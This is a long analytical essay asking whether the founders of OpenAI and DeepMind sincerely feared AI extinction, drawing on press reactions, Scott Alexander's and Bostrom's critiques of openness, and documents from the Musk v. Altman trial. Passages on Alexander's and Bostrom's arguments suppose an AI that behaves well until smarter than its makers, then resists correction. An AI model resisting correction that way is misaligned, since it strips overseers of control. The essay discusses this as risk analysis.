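Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". He had argued against Bostrom in public, and *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines* (Lashinsky, 2015) quotes his rebuttal, "AI won't exterminate us." Etzioni expected it to help people tackle real problems instead. But he told Khatchadourian that much of the disagreement was about timescale, and that nobody responsible would predict anything remotely like true AI within five to ten years. He conceded that the field would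 one day have to face profound philosophical questions and that he might be wrong about the pace. "Show me the evidence," he said. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, was blunter, and thought it ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away".

The sceptics' forecasts had a mixed record even then. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that getting computers to describe the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research, at least twenty years long. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the system was only associating objects with words and did not understand what it saw. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook and supported Bostrom, liked to remind colleagues that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and that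 Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the day after Rutherford spoke. Such a story is a fair reply to anyone who treats an expert's confidence as proof that superintelligence is far off, though it can't show that superintelligence is near.

None of these researchers accused the founders of lying. If Ng and Etzioni were right, Musk and Altman were sincere but mistaken. Calling the fear promotion is a different complaint, which could be true even if the danger were real. Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher and writer, came closest to making it when he told Khatchadourian that "this is not an honest conversation". But he had a religious motive in mind. He thought people were turning to metaphysics to cope with the human condition and dramatising their beliefs with "an end-of-days scenario", which would mean they were deceiving themselves more than anyone else.

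### Zuckerberg asks Musk to tone it down

At least one technology company wanted less talk of danger. In *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz describes how Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg also invited some of Facebook's prominent researchers to back him up, including Yann LeCun, who ran its AI laboratory. Obsolete's 2024 article *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* retells the episode.

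According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with their sudden push into AI. When an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he publicly dismissed it as "more hysterical".

Zuckerberg thought talk of extinction would hurt Facebook, which counts against the idea that such talk was simply good for the AI business. But Facebook in 2014 had billions in advertising revenue to protect and regulators to worry about. A new laboratory with no products had much less to lose from alarm, and perhaps something to gain, so his reaction is weak evidence about what attracted funding to DeepMind before its sale or to OpenAI at its launch.

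### The press on OpenAI's launch

OpenAI's claim about its own motives invited questions about them. In its announcement, quoted in AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015), OpenAI wrote of the need for an institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

Some journalists accepted this. MIT Technology Review presented OpenAI as a practical response to a danger that had so far produced mostly "hand-wringing". Its reporter had spent the week in Montreal at NIPS, the main machine-learning conference, and saw little in most of the technical work to make anyone fear for humanity. He thought even toddler-level intelligence would need much more than deep learning. Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* was more reserved, saying that a Silicon Valley supergroup had united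 to keep AI open, "so they say". Lashinsky, a Fortune columnist, wasn't frightened of intelligent machines at all. He endorsed a colleague's complaint that the project had plenty of tech celebrities and no policymakers or consumer advocates.

The most sceptical readers suspected that OpenAI professed altruism to attract recruits. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thought that the initiative, for all its "high minded talk", was "best understood through the lens of business", according to a summary of his essay in Stratechery (2015). *Here’s Why Elon Musk and Everyone Else Is Betting Big on AI* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported his argument that the announcement could be read as a manifesto or as a recruiting advertisement. Thompson pointed to the sentence "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field." Google, Facebook and Baidu were competing for the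 same few researchers, and Higginbotham thought OpenAI's non-profit status and promise of openness would attract them. Access to data would also attract them, and Altman told her that OpenAI's researchers would be able to use Tesla's. He said he would count the first year a success if the laboratory published "some seminal paper that drives the state of the art forward". Any ambitious research group would hope for that, and it has nothing to do with safety.

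Neil Lawrence, the machine-learning professor who chaired the 2015 NIPS conference, noted in The Guardian's *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (2015) that OpenAI had timed its announcement to coincide with the conference, where it, Google and Facebook all held parties with open bars to attract young researchers. Lawrence welcomed OpenAI's plan to publish its code but doubted that this gave much away. He compared an algorithm to a recipe, which is of little use without ingredients (large amounts of data) and a kitchen (computers). He thought Google and Facebook had probably shared their methods freely because their real value lay in the data they kept.

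On their podcast, Thompson and Allworth asked whether OpenAI's mission was just a "strategy credit", Thompson's term for a choice that makes a company look good and requires it to give up little, when the same choice would require its rivals to give up a lot. If openness was a strategy credit for OpenAI, it was close to the opposite of a costly signal. Bostrom made a similar, more general point a few months later in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He explained that talented young researchers want to publish because it builds their reputations, so a laboratory that wants to hire them has a reason to be open that is "quite independent of any altruistic concern". Sutskever gave recruitment as a reason for sharing research in a private email, which was released years later and quoted by Willison.

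The recruitment argument explains why a selfish laboratory might publish its work. It doesn't show that OpenAI was selfish, because a laboratory truly worried about safety would have needed good researchers just as much.

Other critics accepted that OpenAI's intentions were good but doubted its approach. The Slashdot contributor hype7, in *Is OpenAI Solving the Wrong Problem?*, summarised a Harvard Business Review article that asked why the century's greatest technology entrepreneurs were stepping outside the system that had made them successful, and whether removing the profit motive from one organisation would be enough. Robohub's *Artificial Intelligence and Nonprofits* (2015) also doubted that being a non-profit was enough to meet such large goals. The ethicist Patrick Lin asked in MIT Technology Review (2015) who would get to define a good outcome. He noted that some backers were known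 for libertarian views that the public might not share, and he thought Tesla's testing of self-driving software on public roads was ethically questionable.

### Scott Alexander's "Should AI Be Open?"

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, took the founders' fears at face value but argued that their remedy would make things worse. He began with an imagined history in which some rich and thoughtful people in the 1920s foresee the atomic bomb and fear that whichever country controls the uranium will rule the world. They pay physicists to look for another kind of bomb, and the physicists find one that anybody can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, but anyone who builds it slightly wrong blows up half the planet. The funders send instructions to every household, which prevents any country from monopolising the bomb, but within a week the whole planet has been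 destroyed.

Sharing an AI design protects people from a tyrant who would otherwise own the only copy, but it endangers them if the AI is likely to cause harm by accident. Alexander thought OpenAI's co-chairs had considered only the tyrant. He objected that when Levy asked them about Dr. Evil, both sides discussed who would use a superhuman machine "as if it were a microwave". Alexander wrote that he would "cry tears of joy" if a villain really could use the first superintelligence, because it would mean somebody had worked out how to control one.

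He then replaced Dr. Evil with two researchers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and is willing to spend years testing. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a long lead. If Dr. Good publishes his work, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download the work and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

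How much this matters depends on the speed of progress. If AI improves slowly past human level, many groups will have machines of about equal ability and time to adjust them, and Alexander agreed that OpenAI's plan made most sense in that case. If progress is sudden, there is little time between the first useful AI and one that nobody controls, so it hardly matters how many people own a copy. A sudden jump would also make testing less reliable, because a machine that behaves well when it is as intelligent as a cow may not behave well once it is smarter than its makers, and by then it might resist correction.

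Alexander's case for sudden progress was mostly analogy. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, and then only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. People took most of history to build a vehicle as fast as a human and, by his account, four more years to build one twice as fast. These comparisons are suggestive at best, but he didn't have to show that a jump was likely, only that the chance of one was high enough to outweigh the benefits of openness.

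He thought those benefits were small. If one company slowly gained too much power from AI, he argued, the government could break it up or regulate it. If an AI could defeat the American military before anyone had time to respond, progress must have been sudden, and openness would not help. The argument is clever, but it assumes that governments will act against a powerful company while they still can. A company might grow slowly and use its wealth to stop them.

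When Alexander quoted OpenAI's promise to distribute AI widely, he left out the word "safely", the one qualification that addressed his objection. The interview supported his objection better, because in it Altman said without qualification that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone".

Alexander believed that several of OpenAI's backers had read Bostrom and were deeply worried. He hoped they knew something he didn't, or had made an honest mistake. But from talking to people in the field, he suspected that competition had become so intense that careful researchers could no longer keep up, and that OpenAI was "an act of desperation". The Future of Life Institute posted OpenAI's announcement on 11 December and, six days later, republished Alexander's Slate Star Codex post attacking the plan.

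### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

OpenAI's stated answer to misuse was that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad one. Musk told Levy that the best defence was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom called this argument "quite problematic" in his 2016 paper.

He distinguished the control problem from what he called the political problem, which is how to get the people who control an AI to use it for the common good. He thought openness served Musk's aim by making it less likely that a small group would monopolise AI's benefits, but that it probably made the control problem harder.

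If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in their computers and data, so more of them will be close to the lead. Suppose a safety mechanism needs six months' work after the rest of a system is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can add it and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead can't, and among many close competitors at least one will probably go ahead without safeguards. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

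Bostrom also gave a simple model of why openness lets small groups compete. Suppose building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. A lone researcher who works for *y* years finds each idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all *k* with probability *p*^*k*. A team of *n* researchers finds each idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*), so it is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

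With invented figures of *ry* = 0.1 and a team of ten, the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed as a lone researcher if three ideas are needed and everyone keeps their work secret. If other people have already published two of the three, the team is only about 7 times as likely to succeed. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it shows how publication can turn a contest among a few large laboratories into a race with many competitors.

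Bostrom doubted that having many AIs would protect people. He pointed out that having many competing humans did little to protect the other hominid species. AIs built from the same published code might share a flaw, and openness makes shared code more likely. Even simple trading programs had interacted badly enough to cause a stock-market crash in 2010. Having many AIs could protect people if the AIs had different goals and none could seize power alone or in a coalition, but Bostrom thought this might still require a state strong enough to enforce the law on the AIs.

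Bostrom was less hostile overall than Alexander. He thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the near term. He also favoured openness about safety methods and goals, and thought outside experts might correct a laboratory's optimism about its own safety. He thought a credible promise to share AI's benefits could slow a race, since losing would matter less. His doubts were about releasing code and scientific results as AI became very advanced.

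He thanked Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman for comments on the paper. They ran OpenAI's main rival, so they stood to gain from arguments against giving research away, though an acknowledgment doesn't show that they influenced or agreed with his conclusions. Suleyman's name is slightly surprising, because he had called existential risk a distraction the year before.

### The charge that OpenAI was fuelling a race

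By April 2017 the blogger Benjamin Hoffman was arguing that OpenAI had made humanity less safe simply by existing. He thought DeepMind had once had a large enough lead to stop and check its work. A credible rival made that harder, even if both were careful, because each might skip precautions for fear that the other would finish first.

Hoffman thought it more likely that neither lab's research led towards superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI was drawing money and attention away from people working directly on alignment. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had just made the biggest grant in its history, to OpenAI, in return for a seat on the board. The grant was larger than its recent grants to four safety organisations combined.

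Commenters raised good objections. Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious AI laboratories before OpenAI existed, so the race had never had only one competitor. One reader thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had done far more to stir up competition in Asia. Another pointed out that Sutskever and Brockman had said they would not release dangerous work. Hoffman called this "strategic ambiguity". He added that perhaps people should treat OpenAI as a bid for the "Good Guys AI" brand and distrust all its specific promises. This was an early version of the safety-washing charge, although in his post he had described OpenAI's founders as people trying to do good.

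### Readings that came later

By 2017, then, people had already read the founders as sincere, as mistaken, as recruiting and as starting a race. Some also argued that worrying about extinction distracted from nearer problems, but they included Suleyman and other AI researchers, who wanted more attention for AI's benefits as well as its immediate ethical problems. Critics of the industry later turned this argument into an accusation, described in Obsolete, that technology companies promote fear of extinction to hide the harm and failures of their existing products.

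Critics in 2015 said that OpenAI was using altruism to attract staff. They did not say that talk of extinction advertised the power of its products, and OpenAI had no products yet. The accusation of regulatory capture also seems to have become prominent only later. According to Obsolete, one of the loudest people making it was LeCun, whom Zuckerberg had invited in 2014 to help quieten Musk, when Facebook worried that warnings like his would turn lawmakers against the company.

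## What do the founders' private papers show?

The founders' private papers from these years are public because Musk and Altman, OpenAI's first co-chairs, ended up in court. The papers show that OpenAI's founders feared powerful AI in private as well as in public. The founders also cared a great deal about beating DeepMind, about which of them would be in charge and, in at least one case, about getting rich.

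### How the papers became public

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued the company in 2024. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had persuaded him to fund a charity and then turned it into a business. OpenAI responded in court and also published batches of emails in March and December 2024. An online compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, combines these with emails released through the lawsuit.

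In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed several of Musk's claims against OpenAI to proceed, including fraud and breach of charitable trust, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026) reported. Her ruling quoted Brockman's private journal. Cohen reports in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* that the public learned of the journal only that month, when Musk's lawyers revealed that they had hundreds of pages of it. The trial opened on 27 April. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required the lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m.

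Opponents in a lawsuit chose these documents, and both sides quoted selectively. Musk's lawyers told the court that, in a September 2017 call, he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In reply, OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of the notes from the call. In them, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is a "B-corp or C-corp". (A B-corp, in the founders' usage, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) The longer quotation nearly reverses the meaning of the shorter one. OpenAI's post, however, did not address the most embarrassing passage in Brockman's journal, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounders notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk* pointed out.

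Most of the emails are also to or from Musk, who was OpenAI's main donor, so his co-founders had reason to write what he wanted to read.

DeepMind was not a party to the case, and very little in the record comes from Hassabis, Legg or Suleyman, who appear mostly as their rivals described them. In July 2018, for example, Musk's aide Shivon Zilis passed on a rumour that some DeepMind staff met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they thought Hassabis might spy on them. She had heard it from Altman and another friend, according to Field's list of exhibits in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. We can learn little about Hassabis himself from this rumour, though it does show what people around OpenAI were ready to believe about him.

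### Altman's approach to Musk in 2015

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that "I think the answer is almost definitely not" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would receive startup-like pay. He promised the project would support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

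Even if nobody can stop AI, Altman's argument doesn't show that a new laboratory would make the outcome better. That depends on whether the laboratory would be more careful than Google and whether its arrival would make Google less careful. Altman gave no reason to think Google would be worse, but he didn't need to persuade Musk, who had already tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind and had been warning the public about AI since the previous year. Altman was courting a rich man whose fears he knew, so his email would probably have mentioned those fears whether or not Altman shared them.

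But he had published much the same fears on his blog before he wrote to Musk. In late May, about twelve weeks after his second post on the subject, he was still asking Musk for "any thoughts" on whether the project was a good idea. He might have been thinking about it privately for months, but the email makes it less likely that he wrote the posts to promote a laboratory he had already designed.

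By 24 June Altman had a plan for the laboratory to try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the version of the future that "seems the safest". He added that "safety should be a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious, and Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

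The plan devotes more space to governance and pay than to safety, which it covers in one sentence without describing a method. It also shows that Altman had settled on wide distribution as the remedy within four months of calling for a government agency. He had not given up on regulation, though. He and Musk had been discussing a public letter about it, and he suggested holding the letter until the laboratory was running, when he could present it as based on his own experience of the work. That may be why OpenAI's launch announcement did not mention regulation.

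The plans for safety became a little more concrete that autumn. In October Altman proposed a "Safety Board", starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he wanted bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' contracts that mentioned the rule. These measures would have restrained the laboratory a little, though Altman and Musk would have been approving releases from a laboratory they ran themselves.

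Musk is harder to suspect of flattery in this correspondence, because he was the one paying. In November 2015 he told Altman he would give the project whatever time was useful, even if that meant less time for SpaceX and Tesla. He wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat", "then action should follow belief". He had said much the same in public a year earlier, so his private and public statements match closely.

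### Fear of DeepMind

Musk's first suggestion for OpenAI's name was "Freemind", which he meant as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He returned to this theme in his messages throughout the next three years.

In February 2016 Musk told Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" rose every year. He thought it might not pass 50% within two or three years but would probably pass 10%. Three days later, in a discussion of salaries, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that if it won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy." In December 2015 Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher, had told an interviewer that Musk's warnings concerned a span of tens or hundreds of years. Either Karpathy had misunderstood Musk, or Musk was more alarmed in private than Karpathy realised.

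The distress looks real, but it is about who would own the technology. Musk did not explain how he knew DeepMind had such a philosophy. Hassabis's public statements contain nothing like it.

One email in the record does come from DeepMind's side. OpenAI hid the sender's name when it published the exchange, but the version admitted at trial identifies him as Hassabis. On 2 January 2016 he congratulated Musk on landing a rocket, then told him that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Scott Alexander's essay against OpenAI's plan and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. He may have been worried, or he may have wanted a new rival to doubt itself, and a single email can't show which. At least he was making a safety argument in private, where it couldn't win DeepMind public admiration.

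Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He restated Alexander's argument fairly, calling a sudden jump to superintelligence a "hard takeoff", and did not dispute it. He said it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer, and that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once somebody had built it. He thought it was "totally OK" not to share the science, though sharing was the right strategy for now, at least for recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

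A few weeks earlier Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. So the founders were privately less committed to openness than the public had reason to think, partly for safety reasons. They didn't hide this reservation for long. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired* saying it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

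### The 2017 argument over control

In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that they needed far more computing power than donors would pay for. In a July memo, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that AGI might take less than $10 billion in hardware. He thought that in as little as four years, given the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment. He expected finding that algorithm to take another two to four years. That put AGI in the mid-2020s at the earliest, much sooner than the "decades" that Altman and Hassabis had given the public in 2015. Sutskever was also asking for money, and he promised that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that OpenAI would fix a stubborn weakness of image-recognition systems by the end of August. Neither happened, so he was either very optimistic or writing with his donor in mind.

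Everyone involved agreed that the next step should be some kind of for-profit company, but they spent six weeks arguing about who would control it. Zilis reported to Musk in late August that Brockman and Sutskever had one firm demand, an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying". He wanted a majority of the equity and said he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly.

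The details of his offer, which OpenAI (2024) published, show why his co-founders might have doubted that last part. Musk would appoint four of the first seven directors, and the other founders would appoint three. The board would then grow to perhaps sixteen, which would leave him with a quarter of the seats. But nobody could join unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore block a newcomer, so Musk's control would shrink only if his appointees allowed it.

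On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a letter with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his proposal gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but they wrote that the negotiation had shown them control was extremely important to him. They described OpenAI's goal as "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

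They were nearly as blunt with Altman. They didn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, since his stated reasons kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and wanted to know how it connected to his political goals. They were unsure of his motives even though they had worked beside him for almost two years and had far better evidence than any outside reader of his blog.

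They also criticised themselves, writing that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions and so had not pressed Musk about control. They compared this to the attitude of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. People seldom volunteer such confessions in a negotiation, which makes the letter more believable than most of the correspondence. But they were still bargaining, and the principle in the letter favoured them.

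Musk replied that he had had enough. They could leave and start something themselves or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, but he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. He had a financial reason as well as a principled one. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports a message in which Zilis relayed Altman's account of the views of Holden Karnofsky, an OpenAI board member associated with the funder Open Philanthropy. By that account, Karnofsky was "irked" by the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI stayed a charity, and Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi, who thinks Altman is often less than candid, still judged Altman's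 account of the break with Musk more accurate than Musk's.

### Brockman's journal

Brockman has kept a journal since 2010 to work through decisions. Asked in court who he wrote it for, he said, "Myself." He had nobody to impress, so the journal is better evidence of motive than any of the emails. But he described its style as "chain of thought", so a line may record an idea he rejected a minute later. Some lines are also notes of what other people said.

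In the best-known passage, written during the negotiation with Musk, Brockman weighed both independence and his own fortune. He called the negotiation "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. Then he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

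Press accounts disagree on when Brockman wrote this question, but September 2017 has the best support. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, gives that date in a report on the passages the judge quoted. Cohen describes two entries from that summer, one from August in which Brockman weighed money against the mission and one from September about what to do with Musk. Atkins (2026), in *What Will Take Me To $1B?*, gives no month but places the question days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit.

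The order of events matters more than the month. If Brockman wrote the line while Musk's offer was still open, he was working out what he wanted from a deal that everyone knew was for profit. If he wrote it after assuring Musk that OpenAI would stay a charity, it supports Musk's claim that the assurance was false. The reference to Musk's terms fits the weeks before 20 September, but it could also fit early autumn, because Musk made new demands in October, including two more board seats and a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time.

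Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* reports that Brockman admitted becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation and that "it definitely mattered". At the trial he testified that the mission came first, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. He also disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was now worth almost $30 billion. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asks why he had not given most of it to OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Brockman said that having people read his journal was "very painful" but that it contained nothing he was ashamed of.

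His account is believable. A person can put a mission first and also want a billion dollars, and the later value of his shares doesn't show what he expected in 2017. But the entry does show that money played some part in his thinking.

Another much-quoted passage dates from 6 November 2017, around a meeting with Musk about whether OpenAI would stay a non-profit. Brockman wrote, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and added that if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". Roytburg presents this as written after Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a charity, which makes it sound like a confession. The longer extract that OpenAI published suggests otherwise. In the next lines, Brockman wrote that they should instead tell Musk they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. He described Musk's response later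 in the entry, and Cohen says Brockman wrote parts of the entry before the meeting and parts after. The line therefore reads more naturally as a resolution not to make a promise he might break.

The rest of the entry reflects worse on Brockman. He wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out." He expected a nasty fight if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit company, and wrote that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting the company, only without him. OpenAI says that Musk and his staff knew of the preference for a for-profit, and that nobody ever told Musk they had accepted his conditions. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with Brockman writing that Musk could "correctly" say they hadn't been honest with him.

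He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him [Musk]" and convert it without him, which would be "pretty morally bankrupt". At the trial he connected this with a discussion about removing Musk from the board. Lopatto (2026) reports that he testified that he and Sutskever decided against removing Musk because, although it felt right for the mission, it felt wrong personally. Musk left of his own accord in February 2018, and OpenAI announced its for-profit arm a year later.

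The published extracts contain little about AI being dangerous, but lawyers chose them for a dispute about a company's structure, so this is only weak evidence that Brockman wasn't worried. They do contain a sceptical test of Musk's sincerity. After a conversation with Zilis, Brockman noted that Musk wasn't going to risk his own money or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman wrote, "then why not?" It isn't clear whether the thought was Zilis's or Brockman's. Musk had given tens of millions of dollars, but he could have given far more.

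### Safety as "moral high ground"

On 31 January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman's reply that evening probably shows better than any other document how the founders connected safety with success. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He wanted OpenAI to put more and more effort into the "safety/control problem", rather than the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions. He also wanted OpenAI to make clear that it would not destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race".

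These sentences come from a section headed "Moral high ground", which begins, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." The section lists work on safety among the ways to keep that tool, along with trying to remain a non-profit, giving governments unbiased advice and having other researchers see OpenAI as a source of public good. Musk had used the same phrase on the call in September, saying they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground" while changing OpenAI's structure.

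The sentence about everyone dying, written privately to a man who needed no convincing, supports the view that the founders were sincere, while the heading supports the suspicion of safety-washing. Brockman seems to have believed that extinction was possible and that being known for caring about it was an advantage, and he saw no conflict between the two. He was also trying to keep a donor who feared extinction and was threatening to leave, so his email calls for the same skepticism as Altman's in 2015.

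The papers show the founders struggling for power, but that is poor evidence that they were insincere about AI risk. They thought that whoever controlled the first AGI might control the world, and people who believed that would have fought over board seats even if they cared only about how AGI turned out. The fighting is quite good evidence that each founder trusted himself more than the others. Some people saw only ambition in the papers. In Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, says "It's power" and doubts that anyone still believes the motive is "love of humanity".

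The fear in the papers is also narrower than the fear in Altman's blog posts. Extinction and the control problem come up several times, and on the September call Sutskever described the mission as minimising existential risk by "building friendly AGI". But the founders wrote far more often about the wrong person, usually Hassabis, controlling AI than about nobody controlling it. In February 2018 Zilis told Musk there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he could do it. That December he wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis". OpenAI hid the name in its 2024 post, and Internal Tech Emails' *The Tech Emails Files* restores it from the court record.

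Musk had by then left to work on AI at Tesla. According to *Open AI's direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026), Brockman testified that Musk called a counterweight to Google the most important thing and said Tesla would keep its AGI work secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it". A secret project inside a car company is very different from the "Freemind" Musk had proposed in 2015, and it suggests that beating DeepMind had become more important to him than openness or non-profit control. However, Brockman was a defendant when he testified.

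### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found unanimously, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. His claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment fell outside the statute of limitations, and his claim that Microsoft had aided the breach therefore failed too. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding. Musk vowed to appeal.

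The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. Molo called the decision "technical", and OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, was pleased with it but accepted that it left the question unresolved. The verdict therefore does not show that the founders kept to the mission, or that they got away with breaking it.

A ruling on the merits might not have revealed much about the founders' sincerity either. Sam Brunson, a professor of non-profit law, told Roytburg before the trial that a donor generally can't sue because a charity changes course. Musk would probably have needed an explicit promise that OpenAI would never create a for-profit subsidiary, and Brunson doubted that one existed. Whether the founders kept such a promise would not have shown how worried they were about AI. The jury also heard less about the danger than it might have. Stuart Russell, the AI researcher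 who had supported Bostrom a decade earlier, testified about the risks of AGI, but the judge thought the word "extinction" would be prejudicial and did not let him use it.

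## Was the concern sincere but carefully hedged?

Much of the case for the founders' sincerity depends on when they began to worry, which the court papers barely cover. Legg finished his thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008, two years before DeepMind existed. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that Legg and Hassabis met at a lecture on AI safety. Altman published his blog posts before he asked Musk to help start a laboratory.

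### Before the danger could sell much

In 2010, even AGI was hard to sell to investors. Hassabis was already pitching venture capitalists his two-step plan to solve intelligence and then everything else. He recalled at Stanford that people were "quite confused", adding, "But we really meant it" (reported in McDowell, 2026). If the goal confused investors, a warning that reaching it might kill everyone was unlikely to win many of them over. Musk was an exception, investing in DeepMind after Hassabis alarmed him. But Legg's 2011 answers don't read like a pitch, since he said that simply throwing money at the risks was unlikely to help much and might even make things worse.

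Mallaby sees the same pattern, which he calls "a competitive safety thing", in each laboratory that followed. The early talks between Musk and Altman were about being safer than DeepMind, and a group that thought OpenAI wasn't safe enough left to found Anthropic. The pattern shows that safety mattered to the people these founders wanted to impress, including one another. It is weaker evidence of any one founder's sincerity, because an insincere founder recruiting from the same circle would also have claimed to be safer. Mallaby is also sympathetic to Hassabis, whom he finds "by far the most relatable, normal, and reassuring figure in the field".

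The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" to call talk of extinction a corporate PR stunt, because "these concerns go back decades". He said he had worked in the field since long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed (transcript on openparliament.ca). He is right about the history, so the companies did not invent the fear. They could still have used it, and Krueger allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

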